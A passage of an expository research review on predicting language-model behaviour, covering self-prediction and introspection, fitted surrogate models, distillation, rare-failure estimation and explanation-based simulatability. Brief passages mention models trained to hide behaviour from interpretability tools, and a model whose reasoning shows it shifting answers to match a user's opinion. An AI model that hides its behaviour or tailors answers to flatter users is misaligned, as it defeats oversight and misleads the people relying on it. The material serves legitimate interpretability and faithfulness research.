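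Evidence is mixed on whether models describe themselves better than outsiders do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Some models may have benefited from access to their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't produce any. *The Quine Test* (2026) found no detectable difference between descriptions by the model itself and those by outside observers when both had the same information and instructions.

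Advantages in direct prediction are clearest on tasks with very short responses, such as a word or the letter of a multiple-choice option. They are absent when a model must predict features of long responses, or how often it does something across many situations. A model that simulated itself in a single pass would produce roughly this pattern. However, response length can't be the whole explanation, because Binder and colleagues found no advantage on hints, while Li and colleagues found a large one.

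### Predicting oneself and introspecting

Binder and colleagues call their result evidence of introspection. By their definition, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the first model's training data can't. The definition depends on which model can make the prediction and leaves open how it does so.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate. The description must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has written and can read back. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state. A model with an impulse to say "love" could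 fail this last condition if it completed "I am thinking about" with that word without having registered that it was thinking about love.

Self-simulation could meet the first three conditions without meeting the fourth. To forecast "u", a model needs to compute "Fuji" and find its second letter, but it doesn't need to represent that "Fuji" is what it would say. A model could therefore predict itself well and still lack introspective awareness in Lindsey's sense.

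Lindsey tested for such awareness by adding the pattern for a concept to a model's internal values and asking the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that four open models often reported an injected thought when the researchers had only used the prompt to push them towards a concept. These models may have detected only that something was unusual, though the researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models. Singh and colleagues also say that Binder and colleagues' result is consistent with a model simulating its own processing. They accept this as privileged access, but it doesn't show that the model represents its own states.

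Whether self-prediction counts as introspection depends on the definition. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) defines introspection as a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Song and colleagues asked four commercial models to write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models mostly said "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it. The paper cites Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged access, but Binder's mountain example would probably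 not meet this definition, because anyone who can query the model can send it the original prompt and read the second letter of the response, using about the same amount of computation.

The disagreement over the word "introspection" doesn't affect whether a model simulates itself. A person can predict her own choice by imagining the situation and deciding, without thinking about how she decides.

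### What each explanation implies

If the self-simulation explanation is correct, a model that predicts its own behaviour is a simulator even by strict definitions. It reuses the mechanism that normally produces its responses, and the intermediate result resembles the response it would have given. The process is offline because the model uses the result as a forecast. The forecast also succeeds because the process resembles the target's, as Fisher requires.

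If the model instead relies on learned facts about itself, such as a tendency to name famous mountains, its prediction is information-based, even though the information is about the predictor. This explanation has to account for why a second model trained on the same examples did worse. Perhaps the first model already had some knowledge of itself and needed training to express it. Binder and colleagues think this unlikely because the models predicted themselves so poorly before training, but a model that couldn't yet express its knowledge would also have done poorly.

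A model can simulate a similar but distinct model, but it does so only when its success depends on a process that the two share. Suppose a near-twin of Llama predicts Llama's response by working out its own and assuming that Llama's will be the same. On a factual question, the twin may succeed only because both models answer correctly. If the prompt is instead an unfinished sentence about an unnamed mountain, no continuation is correct, so agreement is better evidence that the two models work alike. This evidence is still not conclusive, because if "Fuji" often follows "Mount" in the text that both models were trained on, a simple table of word frequencies might also predict it.

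Higher accuracy between more similar models is only weak evidence that a simulator must resemble its target. In the study of 21 models, Song and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the same texts. Those probabilities are outputs, and a surrogate whose outputs are closer to the target's will tend to predict it better whether or not it works the same way, so the trend doesn't show that a similar process matters.

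Li and colleagues measured the similarity of internal values, which is closer to what the criterion requires. But their models had to interpret the target's internal patterns, and similar models may have been better at this because they encode information in similar ways. After the researchers trained a translation from the target's internal values to those of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the larger model's score on complete internal states rose from 12.6 to 33.8. The translation made the patterns easier for the larger model to interpret without making the two models work more alike. A better test would compare two surrogates that match the target's outputs equally well but differ in how closely their internal processes resemble the target's. The criterion would gain support if the internally closer surrogate predicted the target better on new kinds of input.

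On present evidence, Binder and colleagues' cross-trained models are best described as information-based predictors, because they learned about the target from examples of its behaviour. Self-prediction may involve simulation when the response is very short. For longer responses and general habits, there is little evidence that models have any resource that a well-informed outsider lacks.

### Separating reuse from stored self-knowledge

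To find out whether a self-trained model reuses its answering process when it forecasts, researchers could change that process and see whether the forecast changes too. They would first give the model the mountain prompt by itself, find the internal values that represent the word "Fuji", and replace them with values that represent "Everest". After checking that the model now responds "Everest", they would make the same replacement while it answers the forecasting question. The model should now forecast "v" if it reuses the process, but still forecast "u" if it uses separate knowledge about itself.

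The replacement has to leave the model's understanding of the prompt intact. If it makes the model behave as though it had read a different prompt, the response and the forecast will both change, even if separate mechanisms produce them.

In *Introspective Coupling*, the closest work to this experiment, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers to multiple-choice questions would change if a hint were removed, using examples of its original behaviour. A second part of the training kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones, but they still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though every example had described the old. When the training examples instead described Llama, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, Qwen's explanations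 still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

Guo and colleagues then copied internal values from the model's processing of one question into its processing of another, at many places in the network, and measured how far each change moved the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a version that skipped the part of training that kept the model's answers stable. That version's explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

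This is good evidence that answers and explanations came to depend on many of the same internal values, but it doesn't show that the model computes its answer and then reports on it. The researchers copied values from the part of the text that contained the question, so some changes may have altered how the model interpreted the question. The other version's answers and explanations also depended on that text, but their correlation was lower, which suggests that altered interpretation doesn't fully account for the result. Replacing only the values that carry the answer would be a stricter test.

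Researchers could also repeat Binder and colleagues' comparison with a near-twin of the target as the second model. Small models trained from different seeds often disagree, so the target and its twin should respond differently to many prompts. If the twin predicts the target correctly only where their responses agree, it is probably working out its own response. If the target predicts itself better than the twin does on prompts where their responses differ, even after the twin has trained on the same examples, general similarity can't explain the target's advantage.

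## Surrogates trained on a target's inputs and outputs

Anyone who can send prompts to a target and record its responses can train another system to imitate it, without access to the target's weights and without a theory of how it works. Suppose a company wants a cheap surrogate that predicts which requests a large model will refuse. The company could build one in four steps:

1. Choose several thousand requests, as similar as possible to those on which the surrogate will be used.
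2. Send each request to the target, ideally several times, and record the responses.
3. Adjust the surrogate's parameters to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the recorded responses.
4. Test the surrogate on requests that played no part in step 3.

The usual loss for predicting probabilities is the log loss. Ezaki and colleagues used it to fit their formulas, which predict whether an agent on a circle will move back, stay or advance. They showed the language model each arrangement of agents many times and minimised

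ℓ = − Σᵢ Σₐ cₐ(i) log qₐ(i) / Σᵢ n(i)

where n(i) is the number of responses to arrangement i, cₐ(i) is how many of them chose action a, and qₐ(i) is the formula's probability for that action. The loss is large when a formula gives a low probability to something the target often does.

For a target that answers "yes" 70% of the time, a surrogate that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.76 if the surrogate's probability is 0.9, and to 1.39 if it is 0.99. Unlike a count of matching answers, log loss is best when the surrogate's probabilities equal the target's.

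If developers have the target's probabilities, they can train on those instead of on sampled responses. This is distillation, in which the target is the "teacher" and the surrogate is the "student". A standard loss comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean:

L = (1 − λ) H(y, q) + λ T² KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, y is the correct answer, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. H(y, q) is the student's log loss on the correct answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The subscript T means both models run at temperature T, which is usually above 1 to raise the probabilities of unlikely answers. A temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% into about 84%, 10% and 6%. The factor T² keeps the KL term's influence on training roughly constant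 when the temperature changes. For a language model, developers apply the loss at every token.

The loss term for the correct answer helps developers who want an accurate small model, but it makes the student worse at predicting the teacher because it pulls the student away from the teacher's mistakes. Anyone who wants to predict the teacher should set λ to 1, which removes this term.

### Early surrogates

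Researchers fitted surrogates to neural networks long before large language models, often to explain what the networks did. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, fits a decision tree to a network. The tree predicts the network's output by following a series of questions about the input. Fewer training examples reach the questions deep in the tree, so TREPAN generates new inputs and has the network classify them.

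LIME, published by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. To find out why a classifier marked an email as spam, LIME deletes random words to make many variants, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The formula's coefficients show which words mattered for that email, but they may be wrong for other emails.

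Other researchers wanted small models that ran faster. In 2006, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used a large collection of models to label new data, then trained one small network on the labels. Hinton and colleagues built on this work.

### Choosing which questions to label

Testers often need people to write or check the correct answers to test questions. Active testing reduces this work by choosing the questions whose answers would be most informative. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used small language models to choose the questions, with the aim of estimating a target's average loss on a large pool from the correct answers to at most a few hundred of them.

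The small model gets a few labelled examples in its prompt and estimates how likely each possible answer to each question is to be correct. The target answers the questions too. A question is more likely to be selected for labelling if the two models' predictions differ greatly. Because this favours difficult questions, a plain average of the target's losses would be too high. Berrada and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on the m-th selected question by

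v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels they can afford, and q is the probability with which they selected the question. If every remaining question is equally likely, the weight is 1. With 1,000 questions and 100 labels, a question that was twice as likely as average to come first gets a weight of about 0.55.

A surrogate with 7 billion weights worked well for a target with 70 billion. Across four datasets and four versions of the target, active testing reduced the error of the estimate by a median of 32%, compared with choosing questions at random. It did badly in one case, where a 70-billion-weight surrogate chose questions from a dataset of film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this to the dataset's many incorrect labels.

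The surrogate estimates the correct answers, and the target still has to be run, so these results don't show that a small model can predict a large one's responses. In the version that needs the least compute, the surrogate also replaces the target while the questions are being chosen, and the questions it is most uncertain about are the most likely to be selected. This assumes that similar questions are hard for both models. If they aren't, the estimate will be noisier, but the weights still prevent it from being systematically too high or too low.

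### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small model to define a distribution of prompts. The paper estimates how often a target produces an extremely long or repetitive response, and this probability is only meaningful for a stated distribution of prompts.

Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Eshra and colleagues draw 200 random numbers, convert them into 40 points among a small model's embeddings, and replace each point with the nearest token. They send the resulting text to the target and measure its response. They use the small model only to help write the prompts, and it never predicts anything about the target, although they call it a surrogate.

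One method for studying rare failures starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that led to the most extreme responses. It generates new prompts by making small changes to the random numbers that produced them, rejecting any change that takes the response below the current cut-off. It then raises the cut-off and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, about a third of the prompts led to responses of at least 20,000 tokens after three rounds, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would probably have produced only one or two responses that long.

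The estimates for one target often changed greatly depending on which model supplied the embeddings. The table gives the probability that a response is at least 20,000 tokens long.

| Target | Prompts from the target's own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

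Models differ in their vocabularies and in how they arrange their embeddings, so the same random numbers lead to different prompts. The two figures for Nemotron therefore describe its behaviour on different sets of prompts, and both can be correct. Eshra and colleagues point out that the two estimates nearly coincide for Qwen3-14B, which shares a vocabulary with Qwen3-0.6B, but the estimates are close only for long responses. For repetitive responses they were 0.04% and 0.6%, which differ by a factor of about fifteen.

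Using the same small model for every target makes the targets comparable. With prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the probability of a very long response ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't estimate how often users would see the failure. The prompts are very different from normal requests, and a safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's replay of recent conversations is much closer to real use, but it can't measure failures this rare without a very large number of runs.

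### Replacing the target in a running system

In some studies the surrogate makes decisions in the target's place. The surrogate in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* predicts whether a simulated person will agree, disagree or be neutral after talking to somebody influential. The researchers trained five kinds of surrogate on the same records of a large language model's decisions. The surrogates ranged from a simple regression on survey attributes, such as age and education, to Qwen3-0.6B, which they fine-tuned to respond to the same prompts as the large model.

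The five surrogates were about equally good at predicting single decisions, as measured by F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a surrogate's predictions of each opinion that were right with the share of actual cases of that opinion it found. On the statement that AI will cause mass unemployment, all five scored between 0.75 and 0.77, but their errors in the overall share of people who changed their minds ranged from 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points.

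As in the earlier example of surrogates that predict refusals, mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the total, while mistakes in the same direction add up.

Even a single network's accuracy varied during training. On a statement about building a city on Mars, its F1 peaked at 0.843 after six passes through the data, but its estimate of the share of changed opinions was off by 7.1 points. After nine passes, F1 was slightly lower, at 0.835, and the error in the share had fallen to 2.5 points. The researchers recommend shortlisting versions of the network by F1 and then choosing the one with the most accurate overall share.

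In test simulations of 10,000 people, the surrogate made none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the decisions, and opinions followed similar paths each time. This is useful evidence that the surrogate can reproduce the general course of opinion, at least in a population of that size. Five simulations of a billion people with different random seeds gave almost identical results, but this consistency is not evidence of accuracy, since a surrogate with the same bias in every run would also give consistent results.

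Ezaki and colleagues tested their formulas more strictly. They distinguished four requirements and stopped work on a formula when it failed one:

- The language model's responses to an arrangement are similar when measured again in a separate batch.
- The formula predicts responses to artificial arrangements left out of the fitting.
- The training data include arrangements like those that a running population produces, and the language model responded consistently to them.
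- The formula predicts the outcome of new runs with the language model.

The two abandoned formulas failed the third requirement. For one, none of the 36 test arrangements had adequate support in the training data, and for the other, only 5.3% of 1,430 did. The training data contained exact matches for these arrangements, but the language model's responses to the closest examples varied too much. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was chance, a change in the commercial model, or something missing from the formula's inputs.

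The remaining formula had a more specific fault. It gave "stay" an average probability of 13% across 30 arrangements, taken from running populations, in which the language model never chose it. The language model did usually stay when the other agents formed two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, and the formula seems to have extended this to other arrangements. Adding a rule to separate nearly perfect balance from everything else reduced this average to about 3%.

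They then tested the revised formula on 44 new runs, with 9 or 17 agents and new strengths of interaction. Its error in predicting how often agents moved was 0.057 lower than the original formula's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its error in predicting how closely the agents ended up aligned was only 0.013 lower, on a similar scale. These runs took 55,600 calls to the language model, about as many as 33 full runs of the original experiment. A surrogate that needs this much testing saves money only if people use it many times.

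### When errors average out

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, proposed a way to predict whether simple surrogates will work. The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is a GPT agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin rebuilt the economy and replaced each household with a formula that has twelve fitted parameters. The formulas imitate decisions that another language model, DeepSeek, made in response to EconAgent's prompts. Collecting 6,000 decisions cost $0.67.

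Itkin tested the surrogates on relationships that emerge across the whole economy and were not used in the fitting. EconAgent had reproduced Okun's law, a relationship between unemployment and output, with a correlation of −0.918. But households that decide at random whether to work produce a correlation of −0.998, because the program calculates output almost directly from the number of people working. Reproducing Okun's law is therefore no evidence that a surrogate imitates its target.

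The link between unemployment and inflation was a better test, because random decisions don't produce it automatically. The published correlation was −0.619, and the closest surrogate's was −0.665. But the published figure came from GPT agents and the surrogate imitated DeepSeek, so comparing them doesn't directly test whether a formula can replace its own target. Surrogates of related models given the same prompt gave −0.78 and −0.84. Itkin concludes that the exact value depends on the model and prompt, and doesn't claim to reproduce it reliably.

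According to Itkin, the accuracy of such surrogates depends mainly on what each agent observes. If every household reacts to the same inflation figure, differences between individuals average out, and the error is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of households. If households in the same region share a distorted figure, their mistakes don't cancel, and adding households to each region doesn't help.

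Averaging can also fail when behaviour doesn't change in proportion to what people observe. Suppose households that know the true inflation figure have a 50% chance of working, those that overestimate it have a 60% chance, and those that underestimate it by the same amount have a 20% chance. If half the households overestimate it and half underestimate it, 40% will work, but a surrogate based on the average perception predicts 50%, and adding more households doesn't remove this error.

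Itkin found an error of this kind in a formula fitted to DeepSeek's decisions. He had predicted that individual mistakes about inflation would average out. They did for spending, but for work the error stayed at 0.018 however many households there were. This was one of two predictions about work that failed, out of five. After seeing the result, he calculated the error that the shape of DeepSeek's response should cause and also got 0.018.

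Small errors may also grow through feedback. If the surrogate's error in one step is at most ε, and each step multiplies existing differences by at most L, the error after T steps is at most ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1). With an error of 0.01 per step, the bound after 20 steps is about 0.09 if L is 0.9, but 0.57 if L is 1.1. The actual error may be much smaller, but accuracy on single decisions that is good enough in a system that corrects small differences can be useless in one that magnifies them.

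The table shows how the five studies use their small models or formulas.

| Study | Predicts the target's single outputs | Helps to estimate an overall figure | Replaces the target in a running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | No, though it can stand in for them when choosing questions | Average loss | No |
| Eshra and colleagues | No | Probability of a failure on a chosen set of prompts | No |
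| *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* | Opinion after each exchange | Share of changed opinions | Yes |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Probability of each action | How often agents move and how closely they align | One formula of three |
| Itkin | Each household's decisions | Relationships in the whole economy | Yes, though the published comparison used a different model |

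### Computational irreducibility

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, argues that there is probably no shortcut for predicting advanced AI systems like the formula for a falling stone. It relies on an ecology paper by Beckage and colleagues, who call a system computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip the steps between its present state and a future one. Even if such a system involves no chance and we know its rules and starting state exactly, we have to let it run to find out what it will do.

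Beckage and colleagues give three reasons why ecosystems are like this: we can't list in advance everything about an environment that will matter to a species, ecological communities are complex, and entirely new situations can arise. The essay argues that the same is probably true of an advanced AI agent and its environment. If so, the most efficient way to predict the agent in detail is to run it in that exact environment. A surrogate that used less computation would have to leave out steps that affect the result, and even a copy of the agent could predict it wrongly if the copy's environment were slightly different.

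The essay presents this as plausible but doesn't prove it. The analogy with ecosystems is strongest for agents that act for a long time, because each action changes what the agent encounters next, and weaker for single responses. A standard language model uses roughly as much computation on an obvious token as on a difficult one, so a narrow task may need only a small part of what the model can do. The opinion surrogates were far from perfect, but they predicted many of a large model's decisions with much less computation.

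A common reply is that coarse predictions need less detail. Nobody can calculate the path of every molecule in a gas, but a simple law gives its pressure. A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program. We can't tell which moves it will make without running it, but if we know roughly how it works, we can predict that it will win. The reader suggests that we might likewise predict whether an AI system is dangerous without predicting everything it does.

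According to the essay, coarse models can make reliable predictions, but these will be limited in scope. Beckage and colleagues also warn that averaging works best when a system has very many parts that mix freely, and that most ecosystems have too few parts or depend too much on local interactions. Itkin's results fit this, since errors averaged out when all agents reacted to the same signal but persisted when groups shared a distorted one.

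Coarse predictions are enough to estimate how many requests a target will refuse next month. They are much less useful for predicting whether an agent will delete a particular file, or for finding a failure that happens once in a million runs. Irreducibility therefore limits low-compute surrogates but does not make them useless.

### Whether fitted surrogates simulate their targets

Fitted formulas don't simulate language models in the strict sense used by philosophers of mind, because they have a completely different architecture and take a few numbers as input instead of text. Ezaki and colleagues showed that this difference matters by giving GPT-5.4-mini the same numbers in different formats and measuring the total-variation distance between its action probabilities. Putting the numbers in a table changed the probabilities by an average of 0.145, and adding irrelevant text changed them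 by 0.414, compared with 0.069 for repeating the same prompt. The formula's prediction can't change in any of these cases, because its inputs stay the same.

These formulas also have no function except prediction, so they don't run offline in the philosophers' sense. They are information-based predictors.

A population of formulas can still simulate a population of language models. It goes through a similar series of states, and its success depends on matching the original in some respects, such as which agents observe one another and when they move. It can therefore satisfy the short version of Hartmann's definition and Fisher's general one, even though no individual formula simulates a language model. Durán's influenza model can likewise simulate an epidemic without simulating how each traveller decides where to go.

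Small language models resemble their targets more closely, because they read the same prompts and also generate text. But in the billion-agent study, the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B predicted single decisions about as well as a regression on survey attributes. Its resemblance to the target evidently gave it little or no advantage there, so by Fisher's test its success is not good evidence of simulation. It might have an advantage on prompts unlike those in its training data, where the regression would have no basis for a prediction.

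When people give a small, ordinary chatbot the target's prompt and treat its response as a forecast, they are using its normal answering process offline. A small language model fine-tuned only to predict the target isn't running offline, because prediction is its function. The small models used by Berrada and colleagues and by Eshra and colleagues aren't candidates for simulation, because neither method uses them to imitate how the target responds.

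Students from the target's own family are the most likely of the three to simulate it. They often have the same vocabulary and a similar design, and may have learned from much of the same data. Some start with part of the teacher's network. DistilBERT, released by Hugging Face in 2019, began with every other layer of its teacher, BERT. Distillation can also pass on traits that are not apparent in the training examples. The normal function of many students is to answer users more cheaply than the teacher, so asking one what its teacher would say can be a genuine offline use.

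The distillation loss depends only on outputs, so two students can have the same loss and reach their answers in different ways. A student with half as many layers can't repeat every step of its teacher's computation, although it might keep the most important ones. None of the five studies distilled a student from the target's own model family, so they don't show how much belonging to the same family improves prediction. Without evidence about its internal workings or its performance on new kinds of input, even a student that closely matches its teacher should count only as a predictor.

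## Predictors that work from an explanation of the target

Some predictors are given an explanation of the target, whereas a fitted surrogate has to find the pattern in the target's responses. The predictor may be a person or a language model, and the explanation may be a sentence, a set of highlighted words or a description of something inside the target. Interpretability researchers, who study how AI systems reach their outputs, use "simulatability" to mean how well somebody who has the explanation can predict the target's outputs on new inputs. They call the predictor a "simulator" however it makes its predictions, so it may or may not simulate anything in the philosophers' sense.

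*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, the predictor gets an input and an explanation, and predicts the target's output. In counterfactual simulation, it gets the target's response to one input and an explanation of that response, and predicts how the target will respond to an altered input.

### The gain from an explanation

A predictor may do well without any explanation, so researchers test it both with and without one. If A is the share of correct predictions, the simulatability gain is

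gain = A(with) − A(without)

A predictor that already does well has less room to improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (A(with) − A(without)) / (1 − A(without))

In a hypothetical example, a bank's model approves or rejects loans and explains each decision in a sentence. A predictor is given one application, the model's decision on it, and a second, slightly different application, and has to predict the second decision. Over 200 such pairs, it is right 140 times without the explanations and 155 times with them. The gain in accuracy is 0.775 − 0.70 = 0.075, and the normalised gain is 0.075 / 0.30 = 0.25, so the explanations provided a quarter of the possible improvement.

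The explanations might have corrected 27 predictions and spoiled 12, but the score would show only the net gain of 15. The normalised gain is also unstable when the predictor starts out nearly perfect. If it improved from 190 correct predictions to 192, the normalised gain would be 0.20, and one more correct prediction would raise it to 0.30.

### ConSim

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models as predictors to compare ways of explaining text classifiers. One classifier reads a short biography and names the person's profession. The explanations consist of "concepts", which are patterns in the classifier's internal values. The researchers described each concept to the predictor in words, usually the five that activated it most strongly. A test has three phases:

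1. In the initial phase, the predictor reads a description of the task. It may also learn which concepts matter most for each profession.
2. In the learning phase, it sees some biographies with the classifier's predictions. It may also learn which concepts mattered for each one.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's output for new biographies, without explanations, because these could give the output away.

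The score is the share of correct predictions in the third phase. Scores from different datasets or classifiers aren't comparable, so the researchers treated each setting as a vote on the methods and counted how often each method beat each of the others. With GPT-4o-mini as the predictor, they ran 24,560 settings for about $7.

Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds up internal states by adding concepts and never subtracting them, ranked first. The sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each internal state with a few active features out of many, tied for second with one other method. Two methods that pack as much information as possible into a few concepts ranked last, below giving no explanation at all. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings, though nobody has established that people would.

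These rankings combine tests that used the real class names with tests that replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Explanations made no significant difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores with the real names, but they clearly helped with the anonymous labels. Poché and colleagues suspected that, when given the real names, the predictor had been ignoring the concepts and classifying the biographies itself.

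### Predictors trained on explanations

ConSim's predictors learned about the target only from a prompt. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) trained new networks with the same architecture as the target to make the predictions. The targets were BERT and BART, two fairly small language models. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another and checking a claim against evidence.

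The explanations highlighted influential parts of the input. Some marked single words, others pairs of words, and others pairs of phrases, with one phrase from each of the two texts. The researchers trained one network to predict the target's outputs from text with these marks and another from the same text without them, then compared the networks' F1 scores. They kept the number of highlighted words equal so that longer highlights wouldn't have an advantage. Pairs of phrases gave the best predictions in 9 of 12 comparisons and improved F1 by up to 7.9 points over no explanation.

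Unlike ConSim, this study also gave the predictors explanations of the test inputs. Finding out which words influenced the target requires running it on the input, so this method can't replace running the target. The highlights may also reveal the output, because the choice of words to highlight is itself information about how the target responded. If the target marks "not" as influential only when it detects a contradiction, a predictor can learn that a highlighted "not" means "contradiction". The researchers considered such leakage a problem for free-text explanations but not for highlights, which in their view add no information beyond the input.

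Pairs of phrases helped predictors most, but they were never the best at identifying the words the target depended on, meaning those whose removal changes its prediction. Every predictor had the same architecture as its target, so the results don't show whether sharing an architecture helped.

### Explanations that models give of themselves

A language model can also explain its own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models on yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign, and paired each case with a similar one from the same dataset. Five other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation for the first. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

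Even with a perfect explanation, a predictor couldn't have reached 100%, because the models' answers vary by chance. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the most likely answer would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for predictions based on its explanations.

Models' own explanations had a small advantage over those of outside models that had given the same answer, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. In every model family, the outside models' explanations achieved about nine tenths of the gain or slightly more. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that didn't require special access to the target.

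Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that these explanations improved predictions by both people and language models, but the size of the improvement depended on how the questions were altered and who made the predictions. Without an explanation, predictors tended to assume that the target would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong.

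Models may be worse at explaining their own behaviour outside such tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain unexpected behaviour in ordinary use, with mixed results. A model can easily name which of a handful of features in a medical record mattered, but it may be unable to identify a parameter's name as the cause of a coding mistake.

Developers can also train a model to be easier to predict. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to questions, such as the user's own opinion, and rewarded the model for written reasoning that let a predictor work out what the model would have answered without the cue. On a test of logical entailment, before training, the predictor detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the model's answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the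 other cases. One trained model wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, which the original model hadn't mentioned.

The improvement was only about two points on more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance. On two of the four datasets, a predictor that saw only the model's answers improved as well, so the gain there came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning.

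Success on this test may not carry over to others. Sun (2026) reports in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that when models were trained on one measure of whether their reasoning reflects how they reach an answer, their gains often did not extend to other measures.

### Predicting neurons from descriptions

The same test works for a single part of a target. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied it to neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small, older model. A neuron is one unit of the network, and its activation is a number that changes from token to token. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron, such as "references to money". Using only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. Each description's score was based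 on the correlation between predicted and real activations. More than 1,000 of roughly 300,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most descriptions scored poorly.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the description is right. Suppose a neuron responds only to currency symbols. The description "references to money" would predict its activity well in passages full of prices, but would wrongly predict a response to a passage about a family fortune that contained no such symbols. Later in 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether each neuron responded to everything that fitted its description and nothing else, and whether changing its activation affected how the model handled the concept. Even the best-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the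 neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

Many researchers have since switched from neurons to the features that sparse autoencoders find, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2024, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues also proposed tests that take less compute, such as predicting whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage instead of predicting its activation at every token. Explanations based on features aren't always better, though. ConSim compared three predictors on a smaller set of tests, and individual neurons ranked above sparse autoencoders for two of the predictors, although not every difference was significant.

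Knowing when a feature is active may not help predict what the model will do. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of a target's response and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the target's behaviour. Claude could look up descriptions of the features active at up to 32 tokens at a time, but these descriptions gave it no advantage over reading the transcript alone. Two other tools that describe a model's internal activity didn't help either, and the results were similar with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

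The tools sometimes changed Claude's predictions, but the improvements and the mistakes cancelled out. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but Claude needed to know whether one caused the other. A check of one tool's output found such a causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The same types of tool had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to hide some behaviour, so they may be better at revealing deliberately added quirks than natural ones.

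### How the score can mislead

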